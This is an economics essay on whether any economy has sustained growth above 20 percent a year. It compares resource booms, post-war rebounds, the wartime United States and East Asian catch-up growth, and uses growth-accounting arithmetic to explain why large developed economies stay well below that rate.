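Several other countries grew by more than 20 percent a year for shorter periods or came close to the five-year average. The figures below are approximate, and those from before 1975 are based on limited data. The World Bank's current series for Libya begins too late to include its boom, so the Libya row uses older estimates.

| Country | Fastest years | Population at the time | Cause | Average over five years or more |
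|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | 1960s | 1.3 to 2 million | Oil exports from 1961 | Above 20% |
| Oman | 1967–1969 | 0.7 million | Oil exports from 1967 | Above 20% |
| Saudi Arabia | 1971–1973 | 6 million | Rapid expansion of existing oilfields | Close to 20% |
| Botswana | 1971–1973 | 0.7 million | Diamond mining from 1971 | Close to 20% |
| Azerbaijan | 2005–2007 | 8.5 million | Caspian oil and a new export pipeline | 21%, but below 20% from the previous peak |

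Oman's five-year average growth easily exceeds 20 percent, although its boom was short. Its economy grew by roughly 66 percent in 1967 and 82 percent in 1968, which tripled output in two years. The five-year average would have been above 20 percent even with no growth in the next three years.

Saudi Arabia is harder to classify. Its oil production rose from about 3.2 million barrels a day in 1969 to 8.5 million in 1974, an average of 21 percent a year. Whether total GDP also grew by more than 20 percent a year on average depends on how fast the rest of the economy grew and how much weight oil has in the GDP statistics.

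Azerbaijan matters most for the question of size because it had far more people than Equatorial Guinea or Guyana. Its economy grew by about 28, 35 and 25 percent in 2005, 2006 and 2007, and then by about 10 percent in each of the next two years, for an average of 21 percent. But output had collapsed in the early 1990s, after the Soviet Union broke up, and in 2004 it was still roughly a tenth below its old peak. Measured from that peak, the average is about 17 or 18 percent. Leaving out 2006 also brings the 21 percent average below 20 percent. Azerbaijan therefore narrowly fails both checks, and a looser definition would include this economy of over 8 million people.

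No country in the clear group had more than about 2 million people. All of them were poor or middle-income when their booms began.

### Macau and Qatar

Macau is a harder test, because it was already rich and its boom did not come from oil. The territory has about 680,000 people and is the only part of China where casinos are legal. In 2002 its government ended a four-decade casino monopoly, and foreign operators moved in. The following year, mainland China began to let more of its residents visit Macau on their own. The first American-owned casino opened in 2004.

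Macao's GDP grew by 26.6 percent that year, according to the World Bank series in Macrotrends' *Macao GDP Growth Rate 1983-2025*. Growth exceeded 20 percent again in 2010 and 2011, at 25.1 and 21.6 percent, the only two consecutive years above the threshold. In the best five years of the boom, 2003 to 2007, growth averaged 14.7 percent. Output nearly quadrupled between 2002 and 2013, growing by an average of 13 percent a year. That is unusually fast for an economy that was already high-income, but well below 20 percent.

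Macau's growth exceeds 20 percent a year in one series, FRED's *Output-side Real GDP at chained Purchasing Power Parities for Macao*, which shows output growing by 22 percent a year from 2006 to 2011. But that series is in PPP prices, and its average falls to 19 percent without 2011. The World Bank's series in national prices shows growth of about 13 percent a year from 2006 to 2011.

An industry that depends on outside customers can also shrink quickly. Macau's GDP fell by 21.5 percent in 2015, when a campaign against corruption in mainland China kept many of the biggest gamblers away. In 2020 the pandemic closed the border, and GDP fell by 54.3 percent. Visitor numbers dropped from 39.4 million to 5.9 million, according to *Main Economic Indicators*, published by Macau's investment promotion agency, IPIM. GDP rose by 23.5 percent in 2021 and fell by 21.4 percent in 2022.

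Macao's GDP jumped by 80.5 percent in 2023, after the border reopened. Macao SAR Government figures show that output more than doubled from a year earlier in both the second and third quarters. Exports of gambling services rose by 343.7 percent over the year, according to Focus Gaming News. The government's *Key Indicators of Economic and Social Development from 2019 to 2024* (2024) reports that GDP in 2023 was still 20.6 percent below its 2019 level. Chaining the World Bank's growth rates shows that output peaked in 2013 and was about 30 percent below that peak in 2023.

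Qatar came closer than Macau. It was already a high-income country when it expanded its liquefied natural gas exports in the 2000s. Growth reached about 26 percent in 2006 and averaged roughly 18 percent a year from 2006 to 2010. Most of this growth came from new workers, as companies recruited abroad and the population roughly doubled over the period. Output per person grew by only a few percent a year.

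The claim that no developed economy has sustained growth above 20 percent therefore still holds, but among small economies it depends on the threshold chosen. If the threshold were 15 percent, Qatar would be a counterexample and Macau would fall just short of it.

### Why large economies cannot repeat this

Guyana's GDP in 2019 was about $5 billion. A production vessel the size of the One Guyana can pump about 250,000 barrels of oil a day, which at $80 a barrel comes to $7.3 billion a year. Even after subtracting a good part of its running costs, one such ship can produce more than the country did before oil.

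For the United States, with a GDP of roughly $30 trillion, growth of 20 percent means about $6 trillion of extra output in the first year and more in each year after that. The world produces about 100 million barrels of oil a day, worth about $2.9 trillion a year at about $80 a barrel. Acquiring the entire world oil industry would give the United States only a one-time GDP increase of roughly a tenth.

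Small economies can also import the equipment. Shipyards in Asia build Guyana's production vessels, and the country's import payments rose by more than 50 percent in 2025, mainly because of one vessel, the One Guyana. Guyana did not have to fund it from domestic savings or build it in domestic factories. In Macau, the stock of foreign direct investment in 2019 equaled nearly 80 percent of annual GDP.

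A large economy could draw on far less spare capacity abroad. Rich economies typically have about $3 of buildings, machinery and other capital for every dollar of annual output. At that ratio, adding $6 trillion of output in a single year requires $18 trillion of new capital, more than half of what the world now invests annually. An industry that needs much less capital per dollar of output would ease this limit, but oil and casinos both need a great deal.

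A very large economy would also have trouble finding enough customers for a boom in one export industry. Guyana produced more than 900,000 barrels of oil a day in the first half of 2026, according to OilNOW's *Guyana earns almost US$2B from oil in first half of 2026*. This is about 1 percent of world production, so the country can double its output without much effect on the price. Macau received about 58 visitors per resident in 2019. To match that ratio, the United States would need almost 20 billion visitors a year, more than twice the world's population. When a very large economy expands one export industry at this pace, it pushes down the price of what it sells. To keep growing, it has to produce a wider range of things and sell most of them to its own residents.

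In a small oil-producing country, residents don't have to buy the output, and much of the income from it never reaches them. *Guyana Oil Exports Reach a Record US$15 Billion in the First Half* (Gómez, 2026) reports that Guyana exported $15 billion of oil in six months, more than half its entire GDP in 2025. The government received almost $2 billion in oil revenue over the same period. Its contract allows the oil companies to keep up to 75 percent of the oil's value to recover their costs. The companies and the government split the rest equally, and the government also collects a 2 percent royalty, so its share is 14.5 percent when cost recovery is at the maximum.

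Net foreign direct investment in Guyana was minus 11.5 percent of GDP in 2025, which the World Bank attributes to oil companies taking their proceeds out of the country. GDP growth therefore overstates how quickly Guyanese incomes rose. The outflow also means that production could grow by 40 percent a year without local spending keeping up, which is not possible in an economy that buys most of its own output.

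## Separate out recoveries from war and collapse

West German output grew by 19.9 percent a year between 1946 and 1950, as the country recovered from the Second World War, according to *Understanding West German Economic Growth in the 1950s* (Eichengreen and Ritschl, 2008). By 1950 it had only returned to its 1938 level. Rebound growth of this kind restores output that a country has produced before.

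### Why output can return so quickly

Suppose a war cuts a country's output from 100 to 50, and output then grows by 25 percent a year for three years. It rises to 62.5, then 78.1, then 97.7, which is still about 2 percent below its level before the war.

Undoing a fall in output takes a larger percentage rise, because the rise starts from a smaller base. If output falls by a fraction d, it has to rise by d / (1 − d) to recover. A fall of 20 percent requires a rise of 25 percent, and a fall of two-thirds requires one of 200 percent. An economy that has lost 90 percent of its output could grow by 20 percent a year for more than 12 years before returning to its earlier level.

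Economies can recover at such rates because a war usually reduces output much more than it reduces the capacity to produce. Building an industry takes decades, since people have to learn trades, design products, set up companies and pay for machines. Most of the skills, designs, companies and machines survive a war, and production may have stopped for lack of only one or two inputs. If a steel mill receives half the coal it needs, it makes about half as much steel, even if every furnace is intact. Repairing the railway bridge that its coal crosses can then double its output.

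West Germany was in roughly this position. From mid-1944, Allied bombers concentrated on electric power, synthetic fuel and the railways, and output fell by about two-thirds within a year. Factories had added so much equipment during the war that industrial capacity was still larger in 1948 than in 1936. The table uses Eichengreen and Ritschl's data, with the output figures for 1944, 1946 and 1950 calculated from their growth rates.

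| Year | Output (1938 = 100) | Coal production (1938 = 100) | Industrial capital (1936 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1944 | 124 | 90 | 136 |
| 1946 | 48 | 39 | 116 |
| 1948 | 64 | 64 | 113 |
| 1950 | 100 | 81 | 122 |

Output more than doubled between 1946 and 1950, while industrial capital grew by about 5 percent. Most of the increase came from total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined). Productivity had fallen by about 40 percent a year from 1944 to 1946, then rose by about 18 percent a year as coal and transport became available again.

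The economic historian Tamás Vonyó told Bocconi University that "West Germany did not restart from scratch", because manufacturing had survived largely intact and millions of refugees from further east had joined the labour force. Many institutions survived too. The occupation authorities re-established the trade unions of the 1920s, often with the same leaders, and rules from the 1930s still governed banking, transport and vocational training.

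### West Germany and Japan after 1945

West Germany's fastest growth came after the currency reform of 1948, when the government also lifted many price controls. The levels in the table imply growth of about 15 percent a year from 1946 to 1948 and about 25 percent a year from 1948 to 1950. The reform probably helped, but the coal shortage was easing at the same time, and the government used Marshall Plan money to invest in coal, steel, power and transport. We can't tell from the timing alone how much each contributed.

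Output in 1950 was 19 percent below its wartime peak of 1944. It grew by 8.0 percent a year in the 1950s, which would have taken it past that peak in about 1953, and then by 3.5 percent a year from 1960 to 1973. Even measured from the low point, growth over the best five years averaged only about 17 percent a year, below the 20 percent threshold, with four years at 19.9 percent followed by one at 8 percent.

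Japan's output fell about as far below its pre-war level as West Germany's but recovered more slowly. *The postwar Japanese economy, 1945–1973* (Kosai and Yamamura, 2010) reports that real output per person in 1946 was 55 percent of its average in 1934 to 1936. Workers could repair a damaged power station, but Japan had no domestic substitute for imported raw materials such as cotton and oil. The war had cut its sea routes, and the American occupation then restricted its foreign trade. *Japan's Postwar Economy* reports that the country had lost 80 percent of its shipping but only 30 percent of its industrial capacity.

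The Korean War eased this shortage. Japan's Ministry of Finance reports in *Fiscal and Monetary Policies as the Economy Stabilized* that American military purchases brought in dollars equal to 25 percent of Japan's export earnings in 1951 and 35 percent in 1952, which paid for more imports. Total output rose by 28 percent between 1948 and 1951, or 8.6 percent a year, and passed its 1934–1936 level. The recovery was fastest in 1948 and 1951, when output grew by roughly 13 percent a year.

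The date of Japan's full recovery depends on the measure. Output per person regained its 1934–1936 level only in 1953, partly because more than five million people had returned from the former empire. Output per person did not pass its higher 1940 level until 1956, according to *Lessons from the Japanese Miracle*.

Japanese manufacturing and mining output fell to 30 percent of its pre-war level in 1946 and then grew by 22 percent a year for ten years. Real national income grew by only a little over 11 percent a year, because farming and services had fallen less and grew more slowly. A forecast that one industry will grow by 20 percent a year is therefore much less bold than the same forecast for a whole economy.

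### How much of the post-war boom was recovery

Economic historians disagree about the growth that continued after output regained its pre-war level. The Hungarian economist Ferenc Jánossy argued that an economy has a long-run trend, set mainly by the skills of its workforce, and that the trend keeps rising even when war pushes output below it. Jánossy (1966) applied the idea to West Germany in *A nyugatnémet "gazdasági csoda"* ("The West German 'Economic Miracle'").

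On this view, an economy that has returned to its previous peak is still well below trend. If the trend rises by 3 percent a year and output takes 12 years to return to its old level, the trend has risen by 43 percent in the meantime. Fast growth can then continue for years before output catches up with the trend. The rule used here counts growth from the previous peak, so it is lenient, because it would remove only part of the rebound.

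The main alternative is catch-up growth, in which Germany and Japan moved workers off small farms, built up their capital and adopted American methods. Dumke's *Reassessing the Wirtschaftswunder* (1990) tested the two explanations against each other in 16 rich countries from 1950 to 1980 and found that both contributed. Peter Temin later studied 15 European countries and found that the share of workers in farming explained growth well, while the size of the wartime fall had no statistically significant effect.

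Eichengreen and Ritschl could reproduce only part of Temin's result. Using the same data and method, they found that the wartime fall mattered in the 1950s, but West Germany still grew about 1.1 percentage points a year more than the equation predicted. Temin had measured the fall by comparing 1938 with 1948, which misses both the wartime expansion and the worst of the collapse. When Eichengreen and Ritschl compared 1941 with 1946 instead, the unexplained part of German growth dropped to about 0.6 points and was no longer statistically significant.

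They also estimated how much the other explanations could contribute. The share of German workers outside farming rose by 1.1 percent a year in the 1950s. Even on assumptions that favor Temin's explanation, this adds only about 0.7 points to annual growth of 8 percent. More capital per worker explains somewhat more. If capital has a weight of one-third, as is standard, growth in output per unit of labour breaks down as

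6.94 = 5.39 + (1/3 × 4.64),

where 4.64 percent is the growth of capital per unit of labour and 5.39 percent is the growth of total factor productivity. Capital therefore accounts for about 1.5 of the 6.9 points.

Eichengreen and Ritschl attribute most of the remaining 5.4 points to recovery from the collapse of 1944 to 1946. Their case is strong for the early 1950s, when productivity was still far below its wartime level. But better methods copied from American factories would also raise total factor productivity, and this calculation cannot separate that effect from recovery. German output per person did return to the long-run trend line they extended from 1900 to 1913, but the line shifts when they start it in 1870, which weakens the comparison.

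Industry-level research suggests that the recovery lasted a long time. Vonyó (2014) found that German industry needed about a decade after 1945 to close the productivity gap left by the war. Vonyó's *Socialist Industrialisation or Post-War Reconstruction?* describes Hungary's growth from 1949 to 1967 as a gradual return to the potential set by its workers' education and skills. Hungary had central planning, so market reforms cannot be the only reason post-war economies grew quickly.

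Japan is harder to explain as a recovery. In 1956 its Economic Planning Agency declared that "our growth through postwar reconstruction is over", yet the economy kept growing by about 10 percent a year through the 1960s. Much of that must have been catch-up growth. The dispute over what counts as recovery makes little difference to the count of episodes above 20 percent, because it concerns growth of 8 to 10 percent a year. West Germany's faster growth before 1950 was plainly a rebound.

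### Later rebounds

Smaller economies have rebounded even faster. The table shows four cases based on the World Bank series. The figures for Liberia and Libya are approximate, and the Bosnia comparison uses current dollars because the country's constant-price series is unreliable before the war.

| Country | Fastest year | Growth that year | Output relative to an earlier peak or pre-war level |
|---|---|---|---|
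| Kuwait | 1992 | 83% | 59% of its 1972 peak in 1992, 91% in 1996 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 1996 | 89% | About half its 1990 level in 1998 |
| Liberia | 1997 | 106% | About a quarter of its 1980s peak in 1997 |
| Libya | 2012 | 87% | About 93% of its 2010 level in 2012 |

Kuwait best shows why the starting point matters, because it was already rich. Iraq invaded in 1990, and its retreating troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in 1991. Output that year was 56 percent below its 1989 level, according to the World Bank data in StatisticsTimes' *GDP of Kuwait* (2024). It then grew by an average of 23 percent a year until 1996. Measured from 1991, Kuwait would count as a developed economy with sustained growth above 20 percent, but growth over the same five years averages only 4 percent a year when measured from the 1989 level. Output did not pass its 1972 peak until 2002.

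Part of Kuwait's rebound came from people returning to the country. Total output rose by 83 percent in 1992, while output per person rose by 51 percent, according to FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for Kuwait*.

Bosnia shows how applying the previous-peak rule mechanically can mislead. The World Bank figure for growth in 1996, as reported by Trading Economics, is 89 percent, while the Penn World Table figure in FRED's *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for Bosnia and Herzegovina* is 54 percent. The larger problem is the pre-war level. In the World Bank series on output per person, published by FRED as *Constant GDP per capita for Bosnia and Herzegovina*, the 1998 figure is 2.9 times the 1990 figure. Taken literally, these figures mean that output per person grew by 23 percent a year over five years from its previous peak, in a country that had just been through a devastating war.

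The 1990 figure is almost certainly too low. In current dollars, Bosnia's GDP fell by 84 percent between 1990 and 1994, and in 1998 it was still only 53 percent of its 1990 level, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for Bosnia and Herzegovina*. Current dollars are a poor measure of growth, but exchange rates and inflation are unlikely to explain such a large disagreement with the constant-price series. Bosnia was also part of Yugoslavia until 1992, so its early figures are reconstructions. Bosnia should be counted among the rebounds regardless of the constant-price series.

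Liberia had lost about 90 percent of its output by the mid-1990s, after years of economic decline and civil war. Its economy roughly doubled in 1997, after the first civil war ended, and grew by more than 20 percent a year for some time afterwards. In 2000 it was still less than half its former size. *Learning from Double-Digit Growth Experiences* (Werker 2012) lists Liberia's recovery among episodes of growth averaging at least 10 percent a year over eight years or more.

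Libya's recovery lasted only a year. Its output roughly halved during the 2011 civil war, then nearly returned to its prewar level in 2012 because the oil industry could restart quickly. Blockades of oil ports and renewed fighting cut output sharply in 2013 and 2014.

### The United States in the Second World War

US growth during World War II is probably the closest a large frontier economy has come to 20 percent a year. It was not a rebound under the rule used here, because output had already passed its previous peak in 1939. The official yearly rates below are from DBnomics' *Gross domestic product (line 1)*.

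| 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 | 1946 | 1947 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.8% | 17.7% | 18.9% | 17.0% | 7.9% | −1.0% | −11.6% | −1.1% |

U.S. real growth averaged 17.9 percent a year from 1941 to 1943. Over the best five years it averaged 14.0 percent, according to the levels in FRED's *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)*. It did not exceed 20 percent in any single year or over five years. Growth exceeded 20 percent only before adjusting for inflation. FRED's *Average of GDP and GDI, current dollars* shows growth of 26, 29 and 23 percent in those three years.

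Much of the growth came from people who had not been working. *Wartime Prosperity?* (Higgs 1992) gives the official unemployment rate, which fell from 14.6 percent in 1940 to 1.2 percent in 1944. Counting people in government relief jobs as employed lowers the 1940 estimate to 9.5 percent. Women, teenagers and retired people also took jobs, and women held 32 percent of civilian jobs in 1943, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). The armed forces grew by almost 11 million people between 1940 and 1944, and military pay counts toward GDP.

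People also worked longer. The average week in manufacturing rose 19 percent, from 38.1 hours to 45.2. The number of people in civilian jobs or the armed forces grew by more than a third. If hours in the whole economy had risen as much as in manufacturing, total hours worked would have risen by about 60 percent between 1940 and 1944, while output rose by 77 percent. This rough calculation suggests that more labour accounts for most of the increase in output. An economy can put its unused labour to work only once, and one already near full employment has much less of it.

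The US government decided what the economy would produce by ordering weapons, rationing materials and stopping the production of civilian cars. It also financed two-thirds of the investment in manufacturing plants and equipment. By 1944, about 40 percent of the labor force worked in the armed forces or defense industries, up from 2 percent in 1940. American industry produced 297,000 aircraft and more than 86,000 tanks between mid-1940 and mid-1945. Factories could expand this quickly partly because the government would buy everything they made.

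Households saw little of this growth. In the official figures, real consumption per person was about the same in 1944 as in 1941. Higgs argues that it fell by about 6 percent between 1941 and 1943, because official price indexes missed black-market prices and declining quality. Private investment fell by 64 percent over the same two years.

Weapons made up so much of the increase that measured growth depends heavily on the prices used to value them. Many had no pre-war equivalent, the government was the main buyer, and their prices fell relative to those of civilian goods. Suppose civilian output stays at $80 billion while weapons output rises from 2 billion units to 20 billion. If each weapon is valued at an early price of $2, total output rises from $84 billion to $120 billion, or 43 percent. At a later price of $1, it rises from $82 billion to $100 billion, or 22 percent.

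The economists John Kendrick and Simon Kuznets made their own estimates. Kuznets corrected for what he considered the overpricing of some war goods and left out most spending on pay and supplies for the armed forces. Higgs went further and removed all military spending. The table compares their results with the official figures. All rows but the first measure gross national product, and the averages are calculated from the index numbers Higgs gives.

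| Estimate | Average growth, 1941–1943 | Change in 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Current official GDP | 17.9% | −11.6% |
| Official, as published in 1990 | 18.2% | −19.0% |
| Kendrick | 13.5% | −8.5% |
| Kuznets, revised | 6.7% | +8.3% |
| Higgs, without military spending | −2.0% | +26.7% |

Higgs's version is useful for judging living standards, but it leaves out real production such as bombers, which take labour and materials to build whether or not they make anyone better off. The other estimates are more relevant for counting fast-growing economies. None of them reaches 20 percent in any year, though they leave wide uncertainty about how close the United States came.

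The estimates differ just as much for the end of the war. Official GDP fell 11.6 percent in 1946, and an older official series that Higgs cites in an article for the Independent Institute shows a 20.6 percent fall. Yet unemployment stayed low and consumption rose sharply. Higgs calls this a spurious depression because the government stopped buying weapons and factories returned to making cars and household goods. Excluding military spending, output rose 27 percent in 1946, but it was only 21 percent higher than in 1941, or about 4 percent a year over the five years.

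Total output did not pass its 1944 peak until 1951. The war also seems to have done less for later productivity than its production records suggest. Field (2018) argues in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* that experience in mass-producing ships and aircraft had little use in peacetime, because the country never again made that mix of goods. In an earlier version of the paper, Field finds that total factor productivity in manufacturing was lower in 1948 than in 1941. American output grew by 5.6 percent a year from 1940 to 1950, a period that includes both the mobilisation and its reversal.

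## Measure how fast catch-up growth has gone

The fastest growth on record across a wide range of industries was in East Asia, where the best decades averaged about 10 or 11 percent a year. Japan, Singapore, Hong Kong, South Korea, Taiwan and China were all catching up with richer countries. None relied on an oil boom, and post-war reconstruction was over before the decades below began.

### The East Asian record

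| Economy | Best single year | Best ten years | Average growth in those years | Income per person at the start (US = 100) | Investment as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 12.9% (1968) | 1960–1970 | 10.7% | 35 | About 35% |
| Singapore | 14.5% (2010) | 1965–1975 | 11% | 20 | 20%, rising to 40% |
| Hong Kong | 17.2% (1976) | 1971–1981 | 9.5% | 40 | 25% to 30% |
| South Korea | 15% (1973) | 1967–1977 | 11% | 10 | 20%, rising to almost 30% |
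| Taiwan | 14% (1976) | 1963–1973 | 11% | 15 | 15%, rising to 25% |
| China | 15% (1984) | 2001–2011 | 11% | 10 | 36%, rising to 47% |

The Japanese average uses growth rates from *Structural Change, Capital Deepening, and TFP Growth in Japan* (Fukao, Makino and Settsu, 2019). The figure for Japan's best year is from Statistics Times' *GDP Growth of Japan* (2024), and the figure for Singapore's is from TradingView's *Singapore Full Year GDP Growth*. Hong Kong's growth figures are from an older UN Food and Agriculture Organization table. The other figures are approximate, and the income comparisons use PPP prices.

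Each average covers the ten years in which that economy grew fastest, and all six still fall between 9.5 and about 11 percent. Growth was somewhat faster over shorter periods. Singapore's output grew by 10.8 percent in 1966 and 12.2 percent in 1967, according to FRED's *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for Singapore* (2021), and growth stayed above 10 percent every year until 1973. Its best five years averaged about 13 percent, well below 20 percent.

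A large country can catch up as quickly as a small one, although it cannot repeat an oil boom like Guyana's. China, with about 1.3 billion people, and Singapore, with about 2 million, grew at nearly the same rate in their best decades.

China also sustained double-digit growth the longest, from 1977 to 2010 by Werker's dating, compared with 1960 to 1969 for Japan and 1962 to 1975 for Singapore. South Korea is missing from Werker's list because the data available in 2012 showed slower growth in the 1970s than later revisions do.

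China's official growth figures may be too high. They imply that GDP per person grew by more than 8 percent a year between 1985 and 2005. The Science and Engineering Indicators table *Real per capita GDP growth rates, by selected region/country/economy*, which is based on independent estimates, puts the rate at 6.6 percent.

China's economy grew 25.5 percent in 1970 according to the Food and Agriculture Organization's table, but about 19 percent according to the World Bank's current figure. By either estimate, much of that growth was a rebound from 1967 and 1968, when output fell during the Cultural Revolution. From the 1966 peak to 1970, growth averaged about 6 percent a year on the World Bank's figures.

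### Where the growth came from

Growth accounting divides an economy's growth among capital, labour and productivity. It usually starts from a simple formula for output, which Sarel (1995), in *Growth in East Asia*, sets out:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital such as buildings and machines, L is labour, and A is total factor productivity. The exponent α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, usually about a third. In terms of growth rates, the formula becomes

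growth of Y = growth of A + α × growth of K + (1 − α) × growth of L.

If α is one-third, increasing capital by 9 percent adds 3 percent to output. Economists can estimate everything in the equation except productivity, A, so they calculate its growth as whatever is left over, which includes any errors in the other figures.

South Korea in the late 1960s provides almost a direct test of what very fast investment can achieve. Young (1994), in *The Tyranny of Numbers*, estimates that between 1966 and 1970 capital outside farming grew by 19.7 percent a year and labour by 10.3 percent. Labour's share of income was 67.3 percent, so output growth breaks down as

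14.4 = 1.0 + (0.327 × 19.7) + (0.673 × 10.3).

Capital grew at almost 20 percent a year and labour at a rate that no country could sustain for long, yet output outside farming grew by only 14.4 percent. Young uses logarithmic rates, and this one is equivalent to an ordinary rate of about 15.5 percent. Manufacturing alone passed the 20 percent threshold, growing at 20.4 percent a year. But a single sector can draw workers from the rest of the economy, which the economy as a whole cannot do.

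Over longer periods, growth in the four smaller economies depended heavily on adding capital and labour. The contributions below, in percentage points a year, come from Young's average growth rates and income shares.

| Economy | Period | Output growth | From capital | From labour | From productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 1966–1991 | 7.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Singapore | 1966–1990 | 8.5 | 6.1 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
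| South Korea, outside farming | 1966–1990 | 10.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Taiwan, outside farming | 1966–1990 | 9.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

Much of the extra labour came from changes that could happen only once. In Singapore, the share of the population in work nearly doubled, from 27 percent in 1966 to 51 percent in 1990, as birth rates fell and more women took jobs. Young also counts better-educated workers as additional labour, and the share of Singaporean workers with at least some secondary education rose from about 16 to 66 percent over the same period.

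Japan relied more on productivity. Fukao and colleagues put its growth at 9.55 percent a year from 1955 to 1970, also in logarithmic terms. More workers contributed 1.9 percentage points, more capital per worker 2.6, and productivity 5.0. They attribute about 40 percent of the productivity growth to better-educated workers and better equipment, which Young's method would count as labour and capital. Excluding that share, productivity grew by about 3 percent a year.

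Young's low productivity estimates are controversial, especially for Singapore. If Singapore had accumulated capital without becoming more productive, the return on each additional machine or building should have fallen. The economist Chang-Tai Hsieh found that it had stayed constant. Hsieh estimated productivity from wages and returns to capital instead of from quantities, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Revised TFP growth for Singapore looks much better* (2012). This method raised the estimate by more than 2 percentage points a year for Singapore and by 1 point for Taiwan, but made little difference for Hong Kong and South Korea.

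Sarel shows how much estimates of productivity growth depend on the assumptions behind them. Under standard assumptions, productivity in the four economies grew by an average of 3.1 percent a year between 1975 and 1990. That average ranges from 1.0 to 3.7 percent depending on the weight given to capital and the years covered. Nobody knows how much capital these countries had in 1960, which is a major difficulty because a low starting estimate makes later capital growth look faster.

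This disagreement matters a great deal for explaining East Asia's success but less for the question of 20 percent growth, because total growth is the same whichever side is right. Even Japan's unadjusted productivity growth was only 6.2 percent a year in its fastest five years, 1965 to 1970.

### What growth of 20 percent would require

A country has to invest enough both to replace the capital that wears out and to add more. The share of output this takes is

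investment share = (growth of capital + depreciation rate) × (capital ÷ output).

Suppose capital is worth three years of output and 5 percent of it wears out each year. Growing capital by 10 percent a year then requires investing (0.10 + 0.05) × 3 = 45 percent of output. Growing it by 20 percent requires investing (0.20 + 0.05) × 3 = 75 percent, which leaves a quarter of output for households and the government to consume.

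None of the six economies invested close to 75 percent of output. Investment in Singapore reached 47 percent of output in 1984, according to Young, and China's peaked at about the same level. Even these rates took time to reach. Singapore's was 11 percent in 1960, and South Korea's took about four decades to rise from around 5 percent to almost 40.

Foreign money can pay for part of the investment. Yusuf describes how Singapore and Ireland attracted multinational companies that brought capital and technology, while migrants added to the workforce. South Korea and Taiwan relied mostly on their own savings and workers. The world as a whole has no outside source of capital or workers.

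South Korea's capital grew by almost 20 percent while the country invested only 20 to 30 percent of output, because it started with so little capital. If capital is worth one year of output, investing 25 percent of output increases capital by 20 percent a year. Once capital is worth three years of output, the same investment rate increases it by only about 3.3 percent, because far more of that investment goes into replacement.

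Even if an economy increased its capital by 20 percent a year, that would add only 0.4 × 20 = 8 percentage points to annual growth, assuming a capital share of 0.4, which is higher than the usual third. Labour and productivity would have to provide the other 12 points for the economy to grow by 20 percent.

If labour grows by 2 percent a year, it contributes 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points, and productivity has to contribute the other 10.8, more than twice Japan's average for 1955 to 1970. If productivity instead grows at Japan's 5 percent, labour has to grow by almost 12 percent a year, which would double the workforce in a little over six years.

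Investment also becomes harder to sustain when output grows more slowly than capital. Suppose capital grows by 20 percent a year and output by 14 percent. After five years, capital has risen from 3 to 3.9 times annual output, and keeping capital growing at 20 percent takes 97 percent of output.

### Why growth slows as the gap closes

As a country catches up, it has fewer methods left to copy, and very fast growth would close the gap quickly. If American income per person grows by 2 percent a year, a country whose income per person starts at a tenth of the American level and grows by 20 percent a year would catch up in about 14 years.

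Japan had much less room than that to catch up by the end of its boom. Its income per person reached 69 percent of the American level in 1973, according to *Japan's Seven Postwar Decades*. At 20 percent a year, it would have closed the rest of the gap in a little over two years. Growth instead fell to about 5 percent in the 1970s and to between 1 and 3 percent after the early 1990s, according to *Japan's High-Growth Postwar Period*.

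Workers can also leave farming only once. In a poor country, a farm worker who takes a factory job usually produces much more, so total output rises even if neither farms nor factories improve. Fukao and colleagues estimate that such moves added 1.2 percentage points a year to Japanese growth in the late 1950s, 1.0 in the early 1960s and 0.6 in the late 1960s. Over the 15 years, the moves raised output by about 15 percent. The gain shrinks as fewer people remain on farms and the gap in output per worker narrows.

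Returns to capital fall too. With a capital share of 0.4, doubling capital while labour and productivity stay the same multiplies output by 2^0.4, a rise of about 32 percent, so output per unit of capital drops by about a third. In Young's figures, output per unit of capital fell by 3.0 percent a year in Singapore and by 3.3 percent a year in South Korea's non-farm economy, while both economies grew quickly.

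Paul Krugman used this argument in 1994 to compare East Asia with the Soviet Union, which had also grown by adding capital and labour until returns fell. Krugman expected East Asian growth to slow sharply, and to some extent it did. South Korea's growth per person fell from 7.8 percent a year in 1985–1995 to 3.7 percent in 1995–2005, according to Science and Engineering Indicators. Singapore's fell from 5.7 to 2.8 percent and Taiwan's from 5.1 to 3.7 percent. China was still much poorer, and its growth rose slightly, from 6.4 to 6.8 percent.

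The Asian financial crisis of 1997 accounts for part of the slowdown, so these figures do not isolate the effect of a narrowing gap. *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2014) shows that fast growth also tends to fade in countries that are still far behind the frontier. But all the countries that came close to the frontier slowed down, and none kept growing at near 10 percent a year after that.

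### Why developed economies have stayed below 20 percent

The United States lacks most of what made the East Asian booms possible. It has no richer country to copy, few farm workers left to move into other jobs, and a large stock of capital that needs constant replacement. Most American adults who want jobs already have them. The country's productivity can grow only as fast as people find new ideas and businesses put them to use.

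The economists Jong-Il Kim and Lawrence Lau, whose estimates are reproduced in *Economic Growth in East Asia*, put American growth at 3.1 percent a year from 1948 to 1990. They attribute about 0.7 percentage points of that to capital, 0.9 to labour and 1.5 to technical progress. Tripling all three contributions would raise growth to only about 9 percent a year, still far below 20 percent.

More investment would raise growth, but not nearly to 20 percent. With capital worth three years of output, investing 21 percent of output makes capital grow by 2 percent a year after depreciation. If the United States raised this share to 45 percent, about as high as China's at its peak, capital would grow by 10 percent. With a capital share of 0.4, that would add 3.2 points to growth at first, for a total of under 6 percent. The gain would then shrink as returns fell, and households would have to give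 up almost a quarter of national output.

The wartime United States and Qatar both raised their labour supply quickly, but a large country near full employment could not easily do the same. Doubling the American workforce in six years through immigration would mean attracting well over 150 million workers, who would all need housing and equipment.

New ideas have not made frontier economies grow as fast as poor countries can when they are catching up. A poor country can install several decades' worth of inventions in a few years, while a frontier economy has to wait for new ones to be developed. Companies then need time to replace equipment, train staff and reorganise their work. Singapore, already rich, grew 14.5 percent in 2010, after almost no growth the year before, during the global recession. But it is a small exporter, and it did not sustain that pace.

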